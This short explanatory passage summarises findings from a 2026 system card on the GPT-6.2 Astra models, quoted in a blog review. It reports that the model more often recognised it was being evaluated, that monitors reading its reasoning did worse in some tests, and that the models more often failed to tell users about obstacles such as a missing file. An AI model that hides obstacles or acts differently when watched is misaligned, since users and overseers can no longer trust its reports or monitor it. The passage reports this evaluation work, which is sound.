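OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. Monitors that read its reasoning also did worse in some tests. In two other tests, OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to tell the user about an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who sees only the answer cannot notice such an omission.
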